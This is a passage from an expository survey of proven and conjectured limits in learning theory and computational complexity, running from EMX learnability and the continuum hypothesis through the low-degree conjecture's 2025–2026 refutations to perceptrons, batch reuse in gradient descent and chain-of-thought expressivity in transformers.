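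If there are ℵ₂ points, Alice needs to pass three, if there are ℵ₃, she needs to pass four, and so on. If there are more than ℵₙ points for every whole number n, no fixed number is enough. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, and the same methods show that it cannot settle the weaker question of whether the number of points is an ℵ with a whole-number subscript. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary in *Nature*, wrote that the problem is learnable if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. That is slightly too strong, because the problem would also be learnable if there were ℵ₂ points.

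Nobody could carry out Alice's strategy, though. The ordering and the lists come from the axiom of choice, which guarantees that they exist without describing them. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proved that no learning function for this problem is Borel measurable. Borel measurable functions include everything one can build from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits, so they cover any method people could realistically use. Hart therefore thinks the paper should have called EMX learning impossible, not undecidable. *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued* (2020) extends his result to the wider class of Lebesgue measurable functions.

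Hart also considers the points between 0 and 1 a distraction. Fractions could label a website's visitors just as well, and since one can number all the fractions, the easy method for whole numbers would then work. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, similarly argues that the result is really about orderings of infinite sets. He suggests requiring the learner to be an algorithm, or allowing only numbers that a computer could produce digit by digit. Either change would settle this problem, but he gives another problem that would remain independent of ZFC.

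Ben-David and colleagues had conceded some of this. In the 2017 version they accepted that the case may never arise in practice, and in 2019 they traced the difficulty to a definition of learnability that requires only a learning function, not a learning algorithm, to exist. The criticism seems right about this problem, but it does not affect Caro's classes, which need only whole numbers and rules that a computer can evaluate.

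### What this leaves open for a particular class

Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out a single procedure that works for all classes, but someone who cares about one class can still look for a proof. Caro built his classes to encode hard questions, and someone working on a practical problem, such as designing a spam filter, is unlikely to come across one by accident. Sometimes one proof covers a whole family of classes. For example, any class made up entirely of intervals has a VC dimension of at most 2, so it is learnable even if nobody can work out which intervals belong to it.

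But a finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a computer can do the learning. Sterkenburg proved this for a class that Sushant Agarwal and colleagues had proposed. For each number s, the class contains a rule that labels a program "yes" if the program halts within s steps when given its own text as input. A computer can evaluate every rule. The VC dimension is only 1, because no rule labels a slower program "yes" and a faster one "no".

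However, no algorithm can learn this class. If one could, it could be used to compute, for any large enough set of programs, a pattern of "yes" and "no" that no rule in the class produces. But one can write a set of programs that each compute the pattern for that set, then halt or run forever to match it. Some rule in the class would then produce the pattern, which is a contradiction.

### Bounds for large neural networks

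For the neural networks behind most current AI systems, the classical bounds are correct but usually far too weak to be useful.

Training a neural network sets its parameters, the many adjustable values it uses to calculate its output. An image classifier in a well-known 2017 experiment had about 1.65 million parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2 to the power of 53 million possible networks, and the formula for finite classes guarantees an error rate of 5% with about 730 million examples. The classifier was trained on only 50,000 images but classified 86% to 89% of new ones correctly.

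In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017) also trained the same network on images with random labels. The network fitted essentially all of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a bound on the gap between performance on training images and on new images depends only on the class of networks, it must hold for both true and random labels. With random labels the gap is as large as it can be, so no such bound can explain why it is small with the true labels.

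A finer version of the counting argument can tell the two cases apart. Before training, fix a code that gives every possible rule a description in bits, with no description forming the beginning of another. Then allow a rule whose description has k bits only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the total failure probability δ, so that simpler rules get larger shares. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all m examples then has an error rate of at most

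(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

In this bound, the length of the description of the rule that the network learned replaces the size of the class. With 50,000 images and a failure probability of 1%, a rule that fits them all has an error rate below 5% if its description is no longer than about 3,600 bits. Reproducing random ten-category labels for these images takes about 166,000 bits in nearly every case, and the bound then exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

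Researchers have since applied this idea to language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) trained models that compress well and obtained bounds that guarantee better performance than random guessing. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor, Granziol and colleagues (2025) studied models whose size grows in proportion to the amount of training text. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per piece of text, how much the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are rounded. The first stays the same as the models grow and the other two shrink, so the bound becomes tighter. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025) argues that bounds of this kind largely explain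 why a network that could fit noise still does well on real data. Such a network favours simple rules that fit the data, even though it can represent very complicated ones.

These bounds are only partly predictions, because people calculate them from a network they have already trained. Estimating them for a larger network that does not yet exist requires assuming that the measured trends will continue. The bounds for language models also concern the average error in predicting text from the same source as the training data. A model can have a low average error and still give false answers, or behave badly on other kinds of input.

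## What can be predicted when nobody can prove a limit?

When nobody can prove that every efficient algorithm fails on a problem, researchers often prove that a narrower class of algorithms fails and predict that the others will fail too. These predictions have agreed with the best known algorithms on many problems. Since 2025, however, researchers have constructed problems that meet every condition for a prediction of hardness but are much easier than predicted.

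### Why the proofs are missing

Turing's argument covers all algorithms, but in practice people more often want to know whether an efficient algorithm exists. For satisfiability, this is the P versus NP question, open since 1971. Two theorems show that whole families of proofs cannot settle it, which explains part of the difficulty.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered proofs that treat programs as black boxes, as Turing's does. Turing's proof would still hold if every program could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. Mathematicians say such a proof relativises.

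Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. The first can answer any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, so it can carry out any search for a solution. The second hides at most one password of each length n among the 2ⁿ possible strings, and reveals only whether a given string is the password. Anyone who has the password can check it in one step, but an efficient algorithm can try only a tiny fraction of the strings, so it can't reliably find out whether a password exists. A relativising proof would have to work with both oracles. It therefore can't show that P and NP differ, because that is false with the first oracle, or that they are equal, because that is false with the second.

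Other attempts use circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. P and NP differ if some problem whose solutions are quick to check needs circuits that grow faster than any fixed power of the input size. Many proofs of circuit lower bounds from the 1980s identify a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that a particular function has it. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if a sizeable share of all functions have the property and a computer can check for it reasonably fast from the full table of a function's values.

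Razborov and Rudich showed that natural proofs cannot give the required bound if strong pseudorandom functions exist. These functions have small circuits, but no efficient test can distinguish their truth tables from random ones. The property used in a natural proof would let us distinguish them efficiently, because random tables have it fairly often and pseudorandom ones never do. Most cryptographers believe that strong pseudorandom functions exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do exist, their existence makes it harder to prove that cryptography is secure.

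These are limits on proof techniques, established in advance. Some later theorems have proofs that do not relativise, but nobody has yet found a proof about P and NP that avoids both obstacles.

### The planted clique

Even a proof that P and NP differ would leave many practical questions open, because it concerns the worst case. The standard example of a problem that seems hard on average is the planted clique. Alexander Wein, a mathematician at UC Davis, uses it to introduce the subject in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025).

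Suppose a network has 10,000 vertices, and a coin toss decides for each pair whether an edge joins them. Someone may then have picked k vertices at random and joined every pair among them, forming a planted clique. The task is to tell whether the network contains one, or to find it.

A planted clique is detectable in principle if it is larger than any that would arise by chance. There are about 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 27 of the 10,000 vertices. Each choice includes 351 pairs, so it forms a clique by chance with probability 2⁻³⁵¹. The expected number of chance cliques of this size is below 10⁻²⁵, so a clique of 27 was almost certainly planted. For large networks of n vertices, the threshold is close to 2 log₂ n, which also gives about 27 here. An exhaustive search for small cliques works above this threshold, but its running time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, faster than any polynomial.

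The simplest efficient test counts the edges. A network without a planted clique has about 25 million, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. A planted clique of 27 adds about 175 edges on average, a clique of 100 adds about 2,500, and a clique of 200 adds about 10,000. Only the clique of 200 would stand out. In general, a clique of size k adds about k²/4 edges, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to n, so the test starts to work when k is a few times √n.

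More sophisticated methods improve on this only by a constant factor. In 1998 Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov published a method that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network. It can find cliques as small as any fixed fraction of √n, but it takes longer for smaller fractions. For 10,000 vertices, 100 is therefore only the rough scale at which efficient methods begin to work. Despite decades of attempts, nobody has found an efficient method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

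As Wein points out, proving that no fast method solves the planted clique problem would settle P versus NP. A clique is quick to check once someone has found it, so if P equalled NP, finding it would be easy too. But nobody knows how to show that the problem is hard by assuming only that P and NP differ.

Reductions provide some evidence. If planted clique is hard for cliques smaller than √n, so are several other statistical problems, because an efficient algorithm for any of them would also detect such cliques. But these reductions are difficult to find, since they must turn random instances of one problem into instances of another with the right probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from proofs that restricted classes of algorithms fail.

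### Low-degree polynomials

One such class consists of polynomials in the data. If a variable for each pair of vertices is 1 when an edge joins them and 0 otherwise, the number of edges is the sum of the variables, which is a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles has degree 3, because each triangle corresponds to a product of three variables. A test of this kind evaluates a polynomial f and reports a clique if the value is unusually high.

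Let Q be the distribution of networks without a signal, called the null distribution, and P the distribution with a planted clique. The low-degree advantage is the largest value of

E_P[f] / √(E_Q[f²])

over all polynomials f of degree at most D. The top is the average of f when there is a clique, and the bottom measures the typical size of f when there is none. A large ratio means that some polynomial is much larger on average with a clique than it usually is by chance. A constant polynomial gives a ratio of 1, so this is the minimum.

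For planted clique, we can work out the maximum without searching through polynomials. We write each pair as +1 if there is an edge and −1 if there is not, so every polynomial becomes a weighted sum of products, one for each set of pairs. Under Q, different products are uncorrelated and each product's square is 1. So to get the square of the advantage, we average the product under P for every set of at most D pairs, square each average, and add up the squares.

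To simplify these averages, suppose each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n. If a set of pairs involves v vertices and all of them are in the clique, the product is 1. Otherwise the product includes at least one coin toss, so it averages 0. The overall average is therefore (k/n)ᵛ, and the set contributes the square of that, (k/n)²ᵛ, to the sum. There are on the order of nᵛ sets of any given shape, so together they contribute roughly (k²/n)ᵛ.

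This is where √n comes from. Larger shapes contribute less and less when k is well below √n, as long as they are not so large that the number of different shapes matters, and more and more when k is well above √n. With 10,000 vertices, single pairs contribute 0.5 when k is 100 but only 0.03 when k is 50. According to the results Wein collects, if k grows as a power of n below 1/2, polynomials of degree up to nearly (log n)² fail to separate the two distributions even weakly. If the power is above 1/2, the edge count is enough to separate them.

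Researchers took a small advantage as a sign that all efficient algorithms fail, mainly because low-degree polynomials can imitate so many of them. The number of times a small pattern appears in a network is itself a polynomial. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix is not a polynomial in the matrix's entries, but the sum of the eigenvalues' 2t-th powers is, and it can reveal an unusually large eigenvalue. Suppose the eigenvalues of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix lie between −1 and 1 when there is no signal, and a signal adds an eigenvalue of 1.1. Without the signal the sum is at most 10,000, and 1.1²ᵗ alone exceeds this once 2t reaches 98. The required power grows only as the logarithm of n, the number of rows, which is why degrees a little above log n became the usual standard for ruling out efficient algorithms.

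The other reason was the method's record. Wein lists dozens of problems, including finding communities in networks and directions of high variance in data, where low-degree polynomials fail where every known efficient algorithm fails. The calculations prove that the polynomials fail, but predicting that all efficient algorithms will fail extrapolates from known algorithms to unknown ones.

In his doctoral thesis of 2018, Samuel Hopkins turned this practice into a precise conjecture. For networks, it concerns problems that meet these conditions:

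- Under the null distribution, the edges are independent coin tosses.
- The planted distribution is symmetric, in that relabelling the vertices does not change it.
- For some constant c > 0, the advantage stays bounded as n grows, even for polynomials of degree (log n)¹⁺ᶜ.
- The test has to work after noise has replaced a fixed share of the entries, chosen at random, with new coin tosses.

The conjecture was that no polynomial-time algorithm can then distinguish the two distributions with success probability approaching 1. In a more general version, a bounded advantage up to degree D would rule out algorithms that run in much less than nᴰ time.

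The symmetry condition exists because of error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can repair errors. In a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random codeword looks like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing. But Holmgren and Wein observed in 2021 that an efficient decoder can recognise a slightly damaged codeword. Shuffling the positions was supposed to stop the decoder from doing so.

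### Parity equations and the role of noise

Parity equations are the reason for the noise condition. Suppose there are n unknown bits, and each equation gives the sum of three of them modulo 2, such as x₁ + x₅ + x₈ = 1. In the planted case, the right-hand sides come from one hidden assignment of the bits, and in the null case, coin tosses determine them.

Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel unknowns, efficiently tells the two cases apart once there are clearly more equations than unknowns, because random right-hand sides soon lead to a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Low-degree polynomials fail until there are about n^(3/2) equations for n unknowns. With 10,000 unknowns, elimination succeeds with 20,000 equations, while the low-degree method predicts that the problem stays hard up to roughly a million.

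The polynomials fail because each of their terms combines only a few equations. A small group of right-hand sides reveals something about the hidden assignment only if every unknown appears in the group an even number of times, so that the left-hand sides cancel. With too few equations, no small group does this. (The same parities also cause difficulties for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.)

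Elimination succeeds because it adds together very many equations, but this also makes it sensitive to errors. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong, the sum of 100 equations is correct only about 57% of the time, and the sum of 1,000 is almost no better than a guess. Researchers believe that with a constant share of errors, the problem really is hard below about n^(3/2) equations. Defenders of the low-degree method therefore say that it predicts the threshold for algorithms that tolerate noise, which Wein considers arguably more meaningful than the true threshold.

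This is a reasonable defence if the data come from measurements, which always contain some errors, but it helps less when the data are exact. The amount of noise also matters. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), by Songtao Mao of Johns Hopkins University, gives an algorithm for equations with five unknowns that goes beyond the usual low-degree predictions when the share of errors shrinks as n^(−0.7). Mao does not count this as a standard counterexample, because the conjecture assumes a constant share.

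But constant noise does not always make parity equations hard. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) constructs systems in which any small group of equations involves nearly as many different unknowns as possible. The unknowns in a small group therefore never all cancel, so low-degree polynomials fail to distinguish the two cases. The unknowns in each equation are also chosen so that the correct right-hand sides form a codeword of a Reed–Muller code, whose entries are the values of a polynomial modulo 2. Existing decoders for these codes can handle very many random errors, so an algorithm can distinguish the two cases even when a third of the right-hand sides are wrong.

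The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of equations, but that number grows faster than any fixed power of the number of unknowns. The equations are in a carefully chosen order, so the example does not meet the symmetry condition. The example still refutes the belief that noise makes parity equations hard to solve whenever no small group of them cancels.

### The conjecture fails

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, May 2025) gave the first refutation that met all of Hopkins's conditions. It hides the values of a secret polynomial p in a network. The polynomial is over a finite field, a number system that here has about n elements. Half of the vertices each get a random input a and the value p(a), and their edges to a small group of special vertices spell out both numbers in binary. A coin toss decides every other edge, and a random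 shuffle of the labels hides which vertices are special.

If p has m random coefficients, any m − 1 of its values at different inputs are independent and uniformly random, just as knowing a random line's height at one point does not tell you its height at another. Any m − 1 edges are therefore distributed like independent coin tosses. Since m can be nearly as large as n, the advantage stays at its minimum up to a very high degree.

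The algorithm tries every choice of special vertices, reads off the pairs of numbers, and runs a decoder that looks for a polynomial passing through enough of the pairs. With 10,000 vertices, each number in a pair needs 14 bits. If noise replaces 1% of the edges, about three quarters of the pairs remain untouched, so the decoder still has plenty of correct ones. Trying all the choices takes about n to the power of log n time, far less than the minimum the general conjecture predicted.

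The algorithm can handle symmetry, which was supposed to stop decoders from working, by first searching for the right vertices. The result shows that noise, symmetry and an independent null distribution together are not enough to justify the general link between degree and running time. But it does not refute the standard version of the conjecture, because the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which is more than polynomial.

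Buhai and colleagues also constructed random matrices whose largest eigenvalue reveals the signal even with noise, while low-degree polynomials fail. That eigenvalue is so close to the others that isolating it by taking powers of the matrix would require a polynomial of very high degree. The conjecture does not cover this example because the entries are not independent under the null distribution.

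*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, March 2026) presents a much more natural problem of this second kind. The data are points in n dimensions. Under the null distribution, they spread equally in all directions and lie at widely varying distances from the origin. In the planted case, a small share of them lies in a subspace with very few dimensions, such as a line, or at the origin.

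In one version, a fraction 1/√n of the points are at the origin, where n is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and about 920 points, we would expect about nine at the origin, whereas the null distribution puts none there. An algorithm only has to check for points at the origin, and it still works if each point moves slightly or if ordinary points replace some of the planted ones. Yet the advantage stays bounded up to a degree of about √n/log n.

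The polynomials miss these points because the rest of the planted distribution compensates for them in the averages. The ordinary points must lie at varying distances from the origin, because if almost all of them were at about the same distance, a simple polynomial in the distance would expose the others. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conclude that the method misses algorithms based on anti-concentration, the principle that a spread-out distribution should not have many points in a very small region.

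The null distribution looks the same from every direction, but the coordinates of each point share a random scale, so they are not independent. The example therefore does not refute Hopkins's conjecture. It does show that symmetry and noise tolerance are not enough without independence. This matters because researchers often apply the method to problems where the null distribution lacks independence.

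In July 2026, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the standard version. Its construction gives each vertex a hidden string of bits and uses polynomials modulo 2 to turn the string into a longer vector. A random rule then combines the vectors of two vertices into a single bit, which decides whether an edge joins them. Mao proved that the strings can be chosen so that no small group of vectors adds up to zero modulo 2. As a result, any set of up to about (log n)² edges consists of independent coin tosses, and other versions of the construction reach higher powers of log n. A random relabelling of the vertices provides the symmetry.

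The test to detect this structure has three steps:

1. Take a small group of anchor vertices, whose number grows as log n, and about √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write a column of bits that lists its edges to the anchors, along with the products of up to a certain number of these edges.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the columns are linearly dependent, and report a planted network if they are.

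In a random network the columns are almost certainly independent. In a planted one, every entry in a column is the value of a low-degree polynomial, modulo 2, in the vertex's hidden bits. There are so few independent polynomials of this kind that the columns cannot all be independent. Noise spoils some columns, but each depends on only a few edges. With 30 anchors and 1% noise, for example, about 74% would remain untouched. The untouched columns are still dependent, whatever happens to the others. The test takes time proportional to n², the size of the input.

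Gaussian elimination was the main example of the fragile methods that the noise condition was meant to exclude. Mao's test makes it robust by applying it to many short columns instead of one long chain of equations. The test works only when the noise is below some fixed level, but this still contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out such a test at any fixed level. Hopkins's conditions are therefore insufficient, even together.

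Mao used ChatGPT models to help find the construction. Early on, he asked whether codes of this type could be made symmetric and still have an efficient decoder, and GPT 5.4 answered that the proposed approach could not do both. The final test does not decode anything, so that answer may have been correct about the approach even though the conjecture was false.

### How far the method can still be trusted

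None of these examples provides a better algorithm for planted clique. Two of the refutations depend on algebraic structure that the researchers deliberately built in, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure if an efficient algorithm can still detect it after noise is added. Nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this. Such a condition also would not cover the example with points at the origin, which has no hidden algebra.

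A small advantage limits how far a polynomial's average can shift relative to its usual variation, but the rest of the polynomial's distribution might still reveal the signal. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in some cases. For a list of n bits whose distribution stays the same under every reordering, they showed that if the advantage is small enough up to a degree of order log n, no test can detect the signal after noise is added, however long the test runs. They could prove this because only the number of ones in the list matters. For matrices with Gaussian entries, they proved only that counting any one pattern of fixed size fails to detect the signal. Ruling out methods based on eigenvalues would require the same result for patterns whose size grows with log n.

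Planted clique does not tolerate noise in Hopkins's sense, because replacing 1% of the edges at random destroys the clique and leaves only an unusually dense group. The conjecture would have covered only this noisy version, even if it had been true. The better reason to expect planted clique to remain hard is that so many people have tried and failed to solve it. Buhai and colleagues think these decades of failure may be as strong as any evidence we have, and they advise considerable caution about new problems that few people have studied.

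This makes the method least reliable where a prediction would be most useful. Cryptographers, for example, have used low-degree calculations to support the security of new systems, but an attacker could look for the kind of structure those calculations miss. For a new statistical problem that closely resembles those on Wein's list, a small advantage is still a good reason to expect the known efficient methods to fail. Wein recommends also checking that low-degree polynomials succeed on the easy versions of a problem, since otherwise their failure on the hard versions is weak evidence. Someone who still wants to look for an algorithm could skip pattern counts and most eigenvalue methods and look for hidden algebraic structure or small clusters of unusual points.

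## How do techniques succeed after a limit has been proved?

The low-degree conjecture failed because it was false. A correctly proved limit can also stop mattering, because every proof depends on assumptions that people can change. They can use tools the proof does not cover. For example, paper folding can trisect any angle, which is impossible with only a compass and straightedge, and sorting by digits avoids the limit on sorting by comparisons. They can also drop an assumption about the setting, or accept a weaker result than the one the proof rules out.

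### Perceptrons and hidden layers

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learns to classify pictures. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) defined it as one that applies a fixed set of simple tests to a picture, multiplies each result (0 or 1) by a weight, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold, but not the tests.

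If each test reads just one input, the machine is a single linear threshold unit. Such a unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so it would have to meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0, 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0, w₁ > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1, w₂ > θ.
- For inputs 1 and 1, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition.

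Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a second outputs 1 only if both are. The output unit weights the first by 1 and the second by −1 and has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

Neural-network researchers knew about exclusive-or well before 1969. The main theorems in the book concern tests that each examine only a small part of a large picture. For example, if every test covers only a region of limited diameter, the machine cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece. A long, disconnected figure can be drawn so that redrawing either end connects it, but redrawing both leaves it disconnected. To classify these figures correctly, the machine's total must rise above the threshold when either end is redrawn. The ends are too far apart for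 any test to cover both, so redrawing both adds the two increases together, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

Another theorem is about parity, whether the number of black points is odd or even. A perceptron that computes the parity of n points needs at least one test that depends on all n of them. Suppose that no test depends on more than k points. If we average the weights over all rearrangements of the points, the total becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of black points. To get parity right, this polynomial has to cross the threshold between 0 and 1 black points, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

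A hidden layer can compute parity without contradicting this theorem. For a picture with n points, the layer has n units with alternating weights of 1 and −1, and unit j outputs 1 if at least j points are black. With three black points the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. Each unit looks at every point, as the theorem requires. The limit stopped mattering once people no longer required each unit to look at only a small part of the picture.

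Minsky and Papert included machines of this type in their list of perceptrons but proved very little about them. They reported an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, and said that confirming or rejecting this was an important research problem. In 1971 they told funding agencies that virtually nothing was known about what such machines could compute, but that they believed the machines could compute little more than a perceptron with small tests. The parity network is a counterexample to that belief, though it does not show that a machine could learn the weights.

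Learning was the real difficulty in 1969, because Rosenblatt's training rule adjusted only the weights of the output unit. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, replaces each sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the error. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) describes a network that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles. He was not very impressed by the speed, but he conceded that readers had taken his 1969 book with Minsky as proof that neural networks were a dead end, when it showed much less. He also conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. He recalled that he and Minsky sometimes needed years to prove or refute one of their intuitions about perceptrons, a machine they knew extremely well, and they had not tested their judgement about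 deeper networks in this way.

### Training on the same examples twice

Backpropagation made it possible to train deep networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on a batch of examples. Theorists have mostly studied one-pass training, in which every step uses new examples, because it is easier to analyse. They found that learning some simple functions this way takes an enormous amount of data.

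Suppose each input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The correct output depends only on z, the position of x along one hidden direction, so that y = g(z) for some function g. The network has to find the direction. Any reasonable g is a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin with He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and which are uncorrelated with one another when z is normally distributed. If

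g(z) = α₀ + α₁He₁(z) + α₂He₂(z) + …,

the information exponent p is the smallest k above 0 for which αₖ is not zero. In words, it is the lowest degree at which the output has any correlation with the hidden direction.

If y = z³ − 3z, for example, the average of yz is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. The output therefore has no linear correlation with the hidden direction. It has no quadratic correlation either, so p is 3. (The function y = z³ looks similar, but the average of yz is 3, so its exponent is 1.)

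A random starting direction in d dimensions overlaps with the hidden direction by only about 1/√d. At first, the gradient's pull towards the hidden direction is proportional to this overlap raised to the power p − 1. With 10,000 dimensions and p = 3, the overlap is about 0.01 and the pull about 0.0001. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues proved in 2021 that one-pass training needs on the order of d^(p−1) examples when p is at least 3. With 5,000 dimensions and p = 3, that is about 25 million examples, before any constant factor.

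Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this idea to functions of several hidden coordinates. If every coordinate is 1 or −1, we can write any such function as a sum of products. Let S₁, S₂, … be the sets of coordinates that appear in these products, in some order. The leap complexity is

Leap = min over all orders of maxᵢ |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|,

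where the bars count the coordinates in Sᵢ that no earlier product contains. It is the largest number of new coordinates that the network has to find at once, if it learns the products in the best order. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, because each product adds one coordinate. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, which is the parity of four coordinates, has leap 4. For normally distributed inputs, each new coordinate counts as many times as its degree, so Heₖ(z₁) has leap k, which is also its information exponent.

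Abbe and colleagues conjectured that one-pass training on a function of leap L takes on the order of d^max(L−1, 1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proved a version of this for certain functions and two-layer networks. With d = 100 coordinates, that is about 100 steps for the staircase of four products and a million for the single product. In one experiment, they trained a network on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The error fell in stages, with long plateaus while the network learned the next four or five coordinates.

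They also conjectured that reusing examples would help, but that about d^max(L/2, 1) examples would still be necessary. Their evidence was a lower bound for learners that use correlational statistical queries. Such a learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query slightly inaccurate averages of y multiplied by some function of x. The gradient of the average squared error consists of one average of this kind and a term that doesn't involve y, so the bound seemed to apply to gradient descent too.

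Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, disproved the conjecture by taking just two steps on the same batch. Consider a single neuron whose output is σ(w·x), where w is its list of weights and σ a smooth curve. If the weights start at zero, a first step of size η on one example changes them to a multiple of yx. When the neuron then processes the same example again, w·x is a multiple of y, say cy. The second step therefore adds

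η y σ′(cy) x

to the weights, where σ′ is the slope of σ. If σ is suitably curved, expanding σ′(cy) gives terms in which y², y³ and higher powers multiply x. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y³z is 324, so the cube of the output has a strong linear correlation with the hidden direction, although the output itself has none. With a new example in the second step, w·x would be almost unrelated to y, and these powers would not appear.

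In a simulation with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, reusing the batch for this function gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction after two steps, while one-pass training learned nothing. Neither method learned He₄ within a fixed number of steps. He₄ is even, meaning z and −z give the same output, so no transformation of the output can correlate linearly with z.

A partial overlap does not guarantee accurate predictions. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer network can reach a low error on any polynomial g, whether or not g is even, with about d examples times a power of log d. No method can do much better, since there are about d unknown numbers to find. In the paper's experiment with z³ − 3z, training that reused examples reached a low error with roughly d of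 them, while one-pass training failed to find the direction even with more than d².

Lee and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the correlational lower bound never covered gradient descent on a fixed set of examples. The bound was correct, but people applied it to a technique it didn't cover, and reusing the same data many times was already common practice.

The new result has been proved only for networks with specially chosen activation functions, whose two layers are trained one after the other using each batch exactly twice. The number of examples also grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. For functions that are not polynomials, the number of examples depends on the generative exponent, p*, which is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of y can produce. The training method needs about d^max(p*−1, 1) examples. For some functions p* is above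 2, and a lower bound of about d^(p*/2) examples then applies to the wider class of efficient algorithms that can query the average of any function of x and y.

### Transformers that write down intermediate steps

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reads text as a series of small pieces called tokens. It passes them through a fixed number of layers and outputs the next token. Each layer can process all the tokens in parallel, which makes training fast. But the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text, so a long problem gets no more consecutive stages of computation than a short one.

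In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each internal value grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which are much like the units in a perceptron.

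Suppose someone lines up five cups, swaps two of them at a time, and asks for the final order. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that following any number of such rearrangements is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Most computer scientists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one pass for every sequence of swaps, however long. Such a transformer could still handle all the sequences up to some length.

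This limit disappears if the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new line requires only the previous line and the next swap, which is easy in one pass. The model reads its own output back, so the text becomes a memory and the number of consecutive stages grows with the number of lines. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, with a slight change to the way the model normalises its internal values:

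- If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model gains very little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading of the input. This includes the cups, which have 120 possible orders.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that have efficient algorithms.

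In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues gave a more detailed version, in which T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates.

Later work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that this change depends on the model being able to write things down. Blank tokens only give it more room for parallel computation, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers still cannot get beyond TC⁰ with them. Adding layers also helps, even if their number grows only as the logarithm of the input length. For example, a network can combine 10,000 swaps in 14 rounds instead of 10,000 steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

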